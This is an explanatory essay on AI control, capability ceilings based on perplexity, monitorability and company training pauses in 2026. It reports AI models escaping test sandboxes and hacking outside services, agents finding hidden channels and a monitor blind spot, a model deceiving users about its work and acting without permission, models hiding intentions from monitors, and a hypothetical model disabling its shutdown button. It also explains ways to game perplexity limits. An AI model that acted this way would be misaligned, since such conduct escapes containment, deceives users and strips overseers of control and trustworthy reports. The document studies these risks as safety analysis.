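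Even good AI assistance with alignment research might not help if companies use the same systems to build superintelligence faster. Suppose researchers need 20 years to solve alignment and superintelligence is ten years away. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, alignment will take two years and superintelligence one, so the solution will still come too late. An advocate of control replied that the same objection applies to anything that gives AI developers more options at that stage, but granted that this doesn't make it wrong. A later commenter added that it applies to most alignment plans that don't include a pause in developing superintelligence. Redwood Research says that companies should be very wary of building wildly superintelligent AI, so it doesn't propose control as a reason to go ahead anyway. Control could still help safety research more than other work if scheming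 systems were more likely to sabotage safety research, but participants in the discussion disagreed about whether they would be.

### Safeguards that fail together

Control is meant to back up alignment. Engineers in other dangerous industries also rely on several safeguards at once, an approach known as *defence in depth*. It is often pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where each slice is a safeguard, the holes are its weaknesses, and an accident happens only where the holes line up. AI companies take the same approach to misuse. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes developers who train models to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, and track use after release.

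Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous cases. If they fail independently, all three miss 0.1% of those cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If they always fail on the same cases, all three miss 10%, so the second and third add nothing.

A small shared weakness can remove most of the benefit of combining safeguards. Suppose each of the three safeguards misses 10% of cases, including 1% that all three miss for the same reason. If they otherwise fail independently, together they miss about 1.1% of cases, compared with 0.1% if they were fully independent. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would reduce this to about 1.0%.

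Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how far alignment techniques share such weaknesses. They chose seven techniques:

- *Human feedback* is the standard method for chatbots, which trains a model on people's ratings.
- *AI feedback* replaces some or all of those ratings with judgements by another model that follows written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong generalisation* trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's imperfect answers, in the hope that it will do better than the supervisor.
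- *Debate* has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- *Representation engineering* finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjusts them.
- *Scientist AI* is Bengio's predictor without goals.
- *Iterated amplification* has a person divide a hard task among weaker AI systems, uses the results to train a better system, and repeats the process.

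They then considered seven conditions under which a technique might fail, and judged from the literature which techniques each condition threatened. They ran no experiments. Their table gives these results:

| Condition | Techniques at risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't or won't accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
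| Models learn early in training to fake good aims | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training, for example on insecure code, causes bad behaviour in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging work isn't much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
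| Lessons from alignment training generalise dangerously | All except Scientist AI | None |

The three cheapest techniques, human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, share five weaknesses. All three are additions to the usual way of training a language model, so combining them gives much less protection than three independent techniques would. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these weaknesses but cost more. Dung and Mai expect private companies to be unwilling to pay for them, but suggest that publicly funded projects might be willing.

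Debate and representation engineering make a more promising pair, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly threatens both. But nobody has shown that debate works in training a highly capable general system. Dung and Mai recommend prioritising techniques that fail in different circumstances, even if they are less reliable on their own. For example, if an existing safeguard misses 10% of cases, adding one that independently misses 30% reduces the share missed by both to 3%, while adding one that misses the same 10% as the first doesn't reduce it at all.

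Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of the entries in their table are debatable. They rate iterated amplification as not vulnerable to faked good aims or collusion in the table, but say in their discussion that it may be prone to both. They also count extreme capability as a weakness of Scientist AI in the discussion, but leave this unclear in the table. Two techniques that are vulnerable to the same condition won't necessarily fail in the same cases, and the table doesn't give the likelihood of any condition. It shows where to look for shared failures, but the 1% in the example above can't be derived from it.

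They left monitoring and control out of the comparison, but noted that both are promising additions because they work so differently. Six of the seven techniques share a weakness, which is that they rely on how a model generalises from its training. Control avoids this because it assumes that the model may have turned out badly. But control would fail if the supervisors couldn't judge the work or colluded with the system, or if the system's capability jumped far enough. Such a jump could also defeat alignment training. If alignment and control each fail 10% of the time, independently, both fail 1% of the time. Adding a 5% chance of a jump that defeats both raises the total to about 6%, and most of that risk comes from building a system more capable than anyone had prepared for.

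## A shared ceiling on measured capability

If a jump in capability could defeat alignment training and supervision at once, developers could agree on a *capability threshold*, a measured level of ability that nobody exceeds until stated safeguards are in place. OpenAI proposed an industry-wide threshold in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. On 30 November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued more broadly for limits in *People must remain in control of the future*.

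The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports Pachocki's warning that AI could bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in training "as soon as 2027". He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up with them. In the earlier example where AI sped up all research, superintelligence arrived a year too soon, so a ceiling that delayed it by a little over a year would be enough.

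### Perplexity and log-perplexity

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. The *surprisal* of the token that actually comes next is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Surprisal is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 1/2, and 2.08 when p is 1/8. *Log-perplexity*, also known as cross-entropy loss, is the average surprisal per token, and *perplexity* is e raised to the power of that average.

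Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The surprisals are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their mean, 1.39, is the log-perplexity, so the perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. The model did as well as if it had narrowed each token down to four equally likely options.

Better prediction also means better compression. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that a token's surprisal, measured in bits, is the least storage it needs if the reader has the same model. Practical coding methods come within a couple of bits of the total surprisal of a long text. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts a model to minimize its average surprisal, which is why Pachocki describes it as training a compressor. In his simplified picture, pretraining creates a model's abilities, and later stages such as reinforcement learning bring them out.

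### The published series

OpenAI has tracked log-perplexity internally for years and has now published its figures from GPT-3.5 onwards. The perplexities in this table assume natural logarithms, which are usual for such figures:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
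| A recent model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | New abilities, as yet unknown |

Differences that look small may accompany large gains in ability. The typical probability given to the right token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year, but according to The Free Press Journal, it began getting answers to long-standing questions one after another when it moved to the recent model, at 0.76.

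Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Yudkowsky's sharper version, that not one person on Earth predicted it. This makes it hard to choose a limit. Engineers can set a weight limit for a bridge because they know roughly what load will break it, but a limit of 0.70 would mark the edge of what developers have seen, and no particular danger is known to lie beyond it.

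The figures also rest on a narrow set of data. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI kept out of training. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little test data.

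Another criticism is that recent models train more heavily on code, which would exaggerate their progress. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against this criticism. Ivanov measured the perplexity of publicly downloadable models on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of scores correlated strongly, and the main result was nearly the same with each.

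### No further until monitoring improves

Lower log-perplexity means a more capable model, so a ceiling on capability is a minimum log-perplexity. Suppose the companies set the minimum at 0.70. A company can watch its model's log-perplexity fall during pretraining and stop the run before it reaches 0.70. It may train any number of models that stay above the minimum. Once researchers have achieved an agreed advance in understanding and monitoring AI, the companies lower the minimum, perhaps to 0.65, and agree on the next advance required before they lower it again.

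Pachocki's example of such an advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer, and these monitors read it for signs of misbehaviour. In the passage quoted in David Manheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), Pachocki expects the main methods of checking alignment to get worse as models approach the 0.68–0.70 range, and models to become more aware of when people are testing or training them. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and how to look for flaws in their safety cases, before anyone uses the models.

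### A limit even for aligned systems

If researchers solved both value specification and corrigibility, most workarounds would become unnecessary. Altman and Brockman would still keep a ceiling on capability. They argue that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it is vastly beyond their understanding. The ceiling could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

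This sounds contradictory at first. A perfectly aligned system would presumably know that people want to stay in control, so it would explain its plans, leave decisions to them and slow down when they couldn't follow. If it took control against their wishes, it wouldn't be perfectly aligned.

The argument is more convincing as a claim about people's abilities. Nayebi's fully corrigible agent still caused a needless loss because its overseer approved everything. People who can't follow a superintelligence's reasons at all would have little choice but to approve or refuse everything. They would still have the right to say no but couldn't use it well. They might also be unable to tell whether a system was perfectly aligned or only seemed to be, so they could never safely assume that it was.

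If Altman and Brockman are right, solving alignment would not by itself end the need for a ceiling. They leave it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. That decision also depends on values, but it is much narrower than deciding what an AI system should pursue.

Perplexity is also an awkward measure for a limit defined relative to human intelligence. Altman and Brockman call it their "closest approximation of model IQ", but an IQ score compares a person with other people. Nobody knows what log-perplexity on OpenAI's code corresponds to human-level intelligence or to twice that level, and "twice" may not be meaningful here.

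### Comparing one company with another

Log-perplexity is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict the same text equally well, each with a total surprisal of 1,000. If one company's tokeniser splits the text into 1,250 tokens and the other's into 1,600, the models score 0.80 and 0.625 respectively. A limit that forbids scores below 0.70 would allow the first model but not the second.

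Manheim points out that this difference affects real companies. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that the company hadn't made a specific proposal and that the scores were easy to adjust. They are right that the adjustment is easy. If the text has 5,000 characters, both models score 0.20 per character. Ivanov also compared 19 models using scores that didn't depend on the tokeniser. Manheim still objects that a company offering a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting.

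Tokenisers may distort OpenAI's own series too. The company changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph doesn't correct for this. Suppose the old tokeniser splits a piece of code into 1,000 tokens and GPT-4's total surprisal is 910, or 0.91 per token. If the new tokeniser splits the same code into 900 tokens, a later model with a total of 819 would also score 0.91, so a 10% improvement would look like no progress.

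Companies would also need to test their models on the same text, and rivals can't use OpenAI's private code. Pachocki lists this among his caveats, according to Mint's *Explained*, but believes that companies could find comparable measures if they committed to transparency. Mowshowitz would initially accept figures that can't be compared across companies, because changes between a company's successive models are informative. Those changes are enough to spot an acceleration, but a shared limit requires companies to measure capability on the same scale.

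A ceiling also reverses the incentive to cheat. Companies usually want high benchmark scores, so the worry is that they will train on the test questions. Under a ceiling, a company with a very capable model wants it to score badly. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, thinks it would surely be easy to raise perplexity while barely hurting the abilities a company cares about. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable.

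A less conspicuous trick would be to multiply all of a model's probabilities by 0.9 and give the remaining 10% to a meaningless token. Every surprisal then rises by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, so a model that really scores 0.68 appears to score 0.785. The company can recover the original model by ignoring the token when using it. An inspector with full access would notice this, but might not notice a model deliberately trained to predict one kind of text badly. Manheim agrees that deliberately sabotaging the score on a known dataset would be trivial, but thinks pretraining perplexity is otherwise harder to game than most plausible alternatives.

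### Progress that perplexity doesn't register

Even an honest score would miss much of the recent progress. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model much more capable without reducing its perplexity. According to Mowshowitz, the score of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. A ceiling set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed most of those improvements. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and log-perplexity had dropped substantially by GPT-6.2.

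Ivanov estimated the size of the gap using the 19 models, all open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that uses a model's log-perplexity and release date to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

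If the same ratio applied to the leading companies, a perplexity limit would roughly halve the speed of progress. Four years under the limit would bring about 28 points of improvement, slightly more than two years would bring without it. Capability would keep rising under the limit, and models that were safe to release when the companies agreed on it might not stay safe. Ivanov doesn't know whether his result applies to the leading companies, especially once a limit leaves post-training as their only way to improve. They would presumably move money and researchers into it, so he may have underestimated the progress that would continue. He still thinks halving the speed would be better than nothing, and might even be the right amount.

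A perplexity limit accounts for better algorithms, which a limit on computing power misses. If a better algorithm trains an equally good model with half the computing power, developers under a computing limit can use the saving to train a more capable one. Under a perplexity limit, they have to stop at the same score however efficient their methods become. Mowshowitz quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, who prefers perplexity for this reason but isn't sure it is exactly the right measure.

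Stein-Perlman objects that researchers would keep discovering better algorithms while companies stayed below the limit, so capability could jump as soon as the limit ended or somebody stole the methods. He would restrict AI research itself, preferably by limiting computing power. Manheim agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is "fundamentally insufficient" and would first stop all training until rules are agreed.

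OpenAI can answer part of this criticism. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Altman and Brockman also want other evaluations alongside it. Testing the finished model's abilities could catch gains from reasoning. But developers would also need to agree on those tests, and Pachocki favours perplexity partly because ordinary benchmarks go out of date quickly.

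Later limits are also hard to space, because nobody knows the lowest log-perplexity that any model could reach. Some of the data is unpredictable. A program may contain a randomly generated password, which no amount of intelligence would help a model guess. If the lowest possible score is 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the avoidable error, and going from 0.70 to 0.65 removes half of what is left. If the lowest possible score is 0.30, going from 0.80 to 0.70 removes only a fifth. Mint quotes Pachocki's warning that smaller gains will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum, so evenly spaced limits could allow larger and larger leaps.

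*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Wilson, 2026) proposes a measure that separates the structure a learner can extract from data from the part that looks random to it. What looks random depends on how much computation the learner has. For example, the output of a pseudorandom number generator follows a simple rule, but a learner with limited computing power can't predict it. The measure may help researchers choose better test data, but it doesn't identify the minimum for OpenAI's code.

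### The number, the verifier and the enforcer

OpenAI has not proposed a number. Pachocki expects new abilities in the 0.68–0.70 range, but he hasn't said whether the first limit should come before, within or after it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he also set no date. It reports objections from Google DeepMind researchers, who say a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and from Microsoft's AI chief, who says companies' scores aren't directly comparable.

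Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observes that Altman and Brockman don't say who would check the scores or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. A verifier would probably need a secret test text, access to the model as it was right after pretraining, and some assurance that the company had no better model elsewhere. The last is the hardest to get, because a company could show inspectors only the models that obey the limit.

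Companies will accept the limit only if it is shared. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI's September 2026 pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost". If every company stops at the same score, none loses customers to a rival with a better pretrained model. They can still compete on reasoning and other post-training, which the limit doesn't cover.

The proposal came from OpenAI alone, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* found no reports of another developer agreeing to it. Altman hopes to build on the White House accord, in which several companies promised to develop common safety standards. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed OpenAI's figures and hoped other companies would publish theirs, and Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to do so. He says Anthropic, which made its own proposals that month,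 prefers tests of capability but has not named a specific alternative to perplexity. Hindustan Times asks whether developers of open-weight models would accept a limit. If one of them released a model beyond the limit, nobody could withdraw the copies.

### What the milestone would require

OpenAI has not said what the milestone is either, apart from Pachocki's example of a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Altman and Brockman want the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on *monitorability*, or how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. How hard this is to achieve depends on how much the monitor has to reveal.

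A modest version would be far easier to achieve than value specification or corrigibility. At OpenAI, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released test data and code for measuring monitorability with a score called g-mean², which is the share of bad cases that a monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of bad cases and clears 95% of innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Companies could agree on a required score. They would need examples of misbehaviour to reach it, but they would not need to specify what people value or build a model that accepts correction.

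However, the score covers only misbehaviour that researchers know how to set up in a test, and models increasingly recognise tests. Researchers would also have to validate the monitor on models below the limit, then rely on it for more capable models not yet built. Pachocki himself expects present methods to work less well as models become more capable. And once a company needs a good score to proceed, the score becomes another proxy, because a model trained until its monitor finds nothing wrong may have learned either to behave well or to hide its reasons better.

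A stricter milestone would require people to establish what a model is trying to do. Guan and colleagues say that chain-of-thought monitoring may already help reveal a model's goals and values. If a later method did this reliably, developers could tell when training had produced a goal they did not intend. Being able to do so would solve a large part of the alignment problem, and it overlaps with the unsolved task of getting a model to report what it has learned internally.

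Even this would leave both of the old problems open, because knowing a model's goal doesn't tell developers which goal to give it and doesn't make the model accept correction. Suppose the monitor shows that a new model at 0.69 would disable its shutdown button to finish a task. The company then knows not to trust the model, but it still needs a way to make the model corrigible or supervision strong enough to contain it. If the rule requires only a working monitor, the company has complied and may move on to the next limit. Requiring the model to pass the monitor's inspection as well would prevent this, but companies would first have to solve much of the problem that the ceiling was meant to give them time to work on.

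Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows, or will soon learn, how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, companies that hold to a strict milestone could wait at the ceiling for many years while post-training continues to make their models more capable.

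## Company pauses and waiting periods in 2026

Until developers agree on a shared ceiling, any slowdown has to come from companies acting alone. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

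The new condition depends on how close Anthropic's competitors are as well as on the danger. Suppose Anthropic is a month ahead of a rival, and neither has adequate safeguards for its next model. Anthropic would have stopped under the old promise. Under the new policy it can continue because its lead is small, and a rival with the same policy can continue for the same reason.

In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or even pausing AI development, provided the leading companies took part and could show they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine. He believed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed.

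### The July incident and the employees' letter

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) recounts that in July, OpenAI's models escaped a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. Anthropic then revealed that three of its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) connects these incidents with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter from AI company employees that now has 1,386 signatures. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

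The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to pause. They think the world may need more time for security measures and oversight. In their view, there is currently no way to slow all the leading developers together, and each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, who ran the 2023 experiments on Goodhart's law, wrote in a personal comment that going slower would give people much-needed time but that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the AI company Safe Superintelligence, added that pacing works only if it is international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

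### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI briefly slowed down on its own. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) attributes the decision to the July incident and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which OpenAI's own rules require stronger safeguards.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Its largest planned run and much of the work on Astra stayed on hold longer. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

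OpenAI used the time mainly to isolate its training environments and to monitor them more widely. The new monitor begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to more capable AI investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A company with a fixed number of chips would therefore get about 17% less work from them, since 1/1.2 is 0.83, which is a noticeable loss but much smaller than the loss from stopping.

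OpenAI later replayed the July incident with the new monitor. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitor raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would probably have been enough time to stop them. But OpenAI built the monitor after studying this incident, so the replay is weaker evidence that it would catch other kinds of attacks.

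The condition for starting the largest run was more ambitious. OpenAI planned to gather "more evidence of alignment" from smaller training runs and evaluations first, but it didn't say how much would be enough. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the run restarted on 28 August, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Because OpenAI didn't state a standard, outsiders can't tell whether the evidence had met one or the company had just become more comfortable.

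### The September pause and how it ended

On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the live internet. A monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models and all internal use of them with tools.

The pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. By then it had cut training off from the internet and had teams of its own agents look for ways out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of what they found. The agents discovered previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own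 services that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. They also found ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

After making repairs, OpenAI concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A more capable model might still find a difficult route that the test agents missed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards. The two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

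The reasons OpenAI gave for resuming were all about containment, monitoring and the ability to shut models down. It did not claim to have discovered why its agents kept trying to get out, or to have trained them not to. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training and so relied heavily on security and sandboxing.

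This is AI control in practice, so OpenAI could resume without solving corrigibility or value specification. In the 11 days, it improved its containment of the models it had in September, but it did not learn what a much more capable model would try to do or whether the same measures would contain it.

### A release stopped by alignment tests

In late September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment concerns. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. She said it also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

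GPT-6.1 Astra was not part of the September pause, and OpenAI did not stop development when it shelved the model. It hopes to train the same base model with more reinforcement learning and turn it into later versions of GPT-6. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. The safety tax was fairly low, since customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work.

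The risk of trying again from the same base depends on how good the tests are. Suppose a misaligned version has a 10% chance of passing them. If OpenAI trains five misaligned versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. To lower that risk, OpenAI would need to improve the tests between attempts or understand what had gone wrong in GPT-6.1.

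### Safety cases before training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed that developers be required to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each level and make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

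The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the three parts of the guidelines. For alignment, developers should clean their training data, avoid rewarding models for exploiting faulty tests, track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds for this that block a run. For containment, they should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes using models from the run. For monitoring, they should watch agents live and store transcripts where nobody can alter them.

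The guidelines also say that automated graders shouldn't see a model's chain of thought. According to ARY News, OpenAI found in 2025 that models can learn to hide their intentions when they know they are being monitored. Keeping the reasoning away from the grader removes one pressure to do this.

Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, lists the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist among the levels of review. Managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Developers should be able to trace everything a misaligned model had been used for, such as generating data or grading other models, so they could undo its influence.

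These rules would make the grounds for resuming a run much clearer than they were in August. They would also bring some evidence about alignment into the decision. But everyone with a veto would work for the company that wanted to train the model, and the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models. His first reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help design more capable successors. He believes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of this. His second reason was the July incident. He worries that in 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over machines across the whole internet and do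 hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei also explained how companies should use the time. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares doing alignment research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can act coherently and deceive people, so researchers can learn from experiments on them how alignment fails. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but he doesn't say which alignment results would be enough to end the postponement.

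He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, to check its safety commitments and training processes. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI followed. Two days later, Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping. Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) quotes him saying that progress should be slower than it could be, partly because safety cases and monitoring are costly.

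On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei welcomed it as support for steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord gives outsiders some chance to see what a company is doing, but it is not legally binding.

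In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned to legislation. He wants a law based on five principles:

1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
2. They must test the models and submit to audits.
3. They must admit embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law must pace the frontier of AI more generally.

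He wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. A company that complied with it could still be sued for harm caused by its carelessness.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. Amodei said no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones until it could detect misuse better.

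The delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. This result is concrete, but like OpenAI's, it concerns security, and nobody has a comparable measure of how much better aligned a model has become. The six-week delay was only 6% to 12% of the one or two years that Amodei hoped to gain.

Anthropic kept selling new models despite the delay. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google was not pausing either, and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company that delays pretraining can also still improve its existing models through further training, which produced nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4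 and GPT-5.2.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, and said the purpose was to protect the model's weights from theft. The post accepts that something was probably postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences, but notes that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. Embedded evaluators could confirm the dates, but they couldn't confirm that the model was ready unless Anthropic had first written down what "ready" meant.

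### What a waiting period does

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model in research to make future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. He says AI cannot yet build its successor without people but may be able to soon.

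How much a waiting period slows a company depends on how much work stops. Suppose it takes 90 days to develop a generation of models, and all progress stops during the wait after each one. With no waiting period, a company develops about 4.1 generations a year. A 14-day wait makes each cycle 104 days long and cuts the yearly number by about 13%, while a 90-day wait halves it. The table also shows what happens if people and older models continue at half speed during the wait, or if AI reduces the development time to 10 days but all work still stops during the wait.

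| Waiting period | Generations a year if all progress waits | If work continues at half speed | If development takes 10 days and all progress waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 4.1 | 36.5 |
| 14 days | 3.5 | 3.8 | 15.2 |
| 60 days | 2.4 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| 90 days | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If all progress had to wait, a 90-day period would roughly cancel that gain, and a 14-day period would cancel little of it. The last column shows why the wait is compared to a control rod, since it takes up more of each cycle as development gets faster. Under a 90-day rule, even extremely fast development could not produce more than about four generations a year.

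That limit disappears if older models may keep working, as Anthropic's rule allows. If an older model could develop a new generation in 20 days, a company could finish four generations during a single 90-day wait. The rule would then guarantee only that people had at least 14 or 90 days to study each model before it helped with research. This is still useful, because people could notice that a model was misaligned before it had a chance to hide flaws in its successors.

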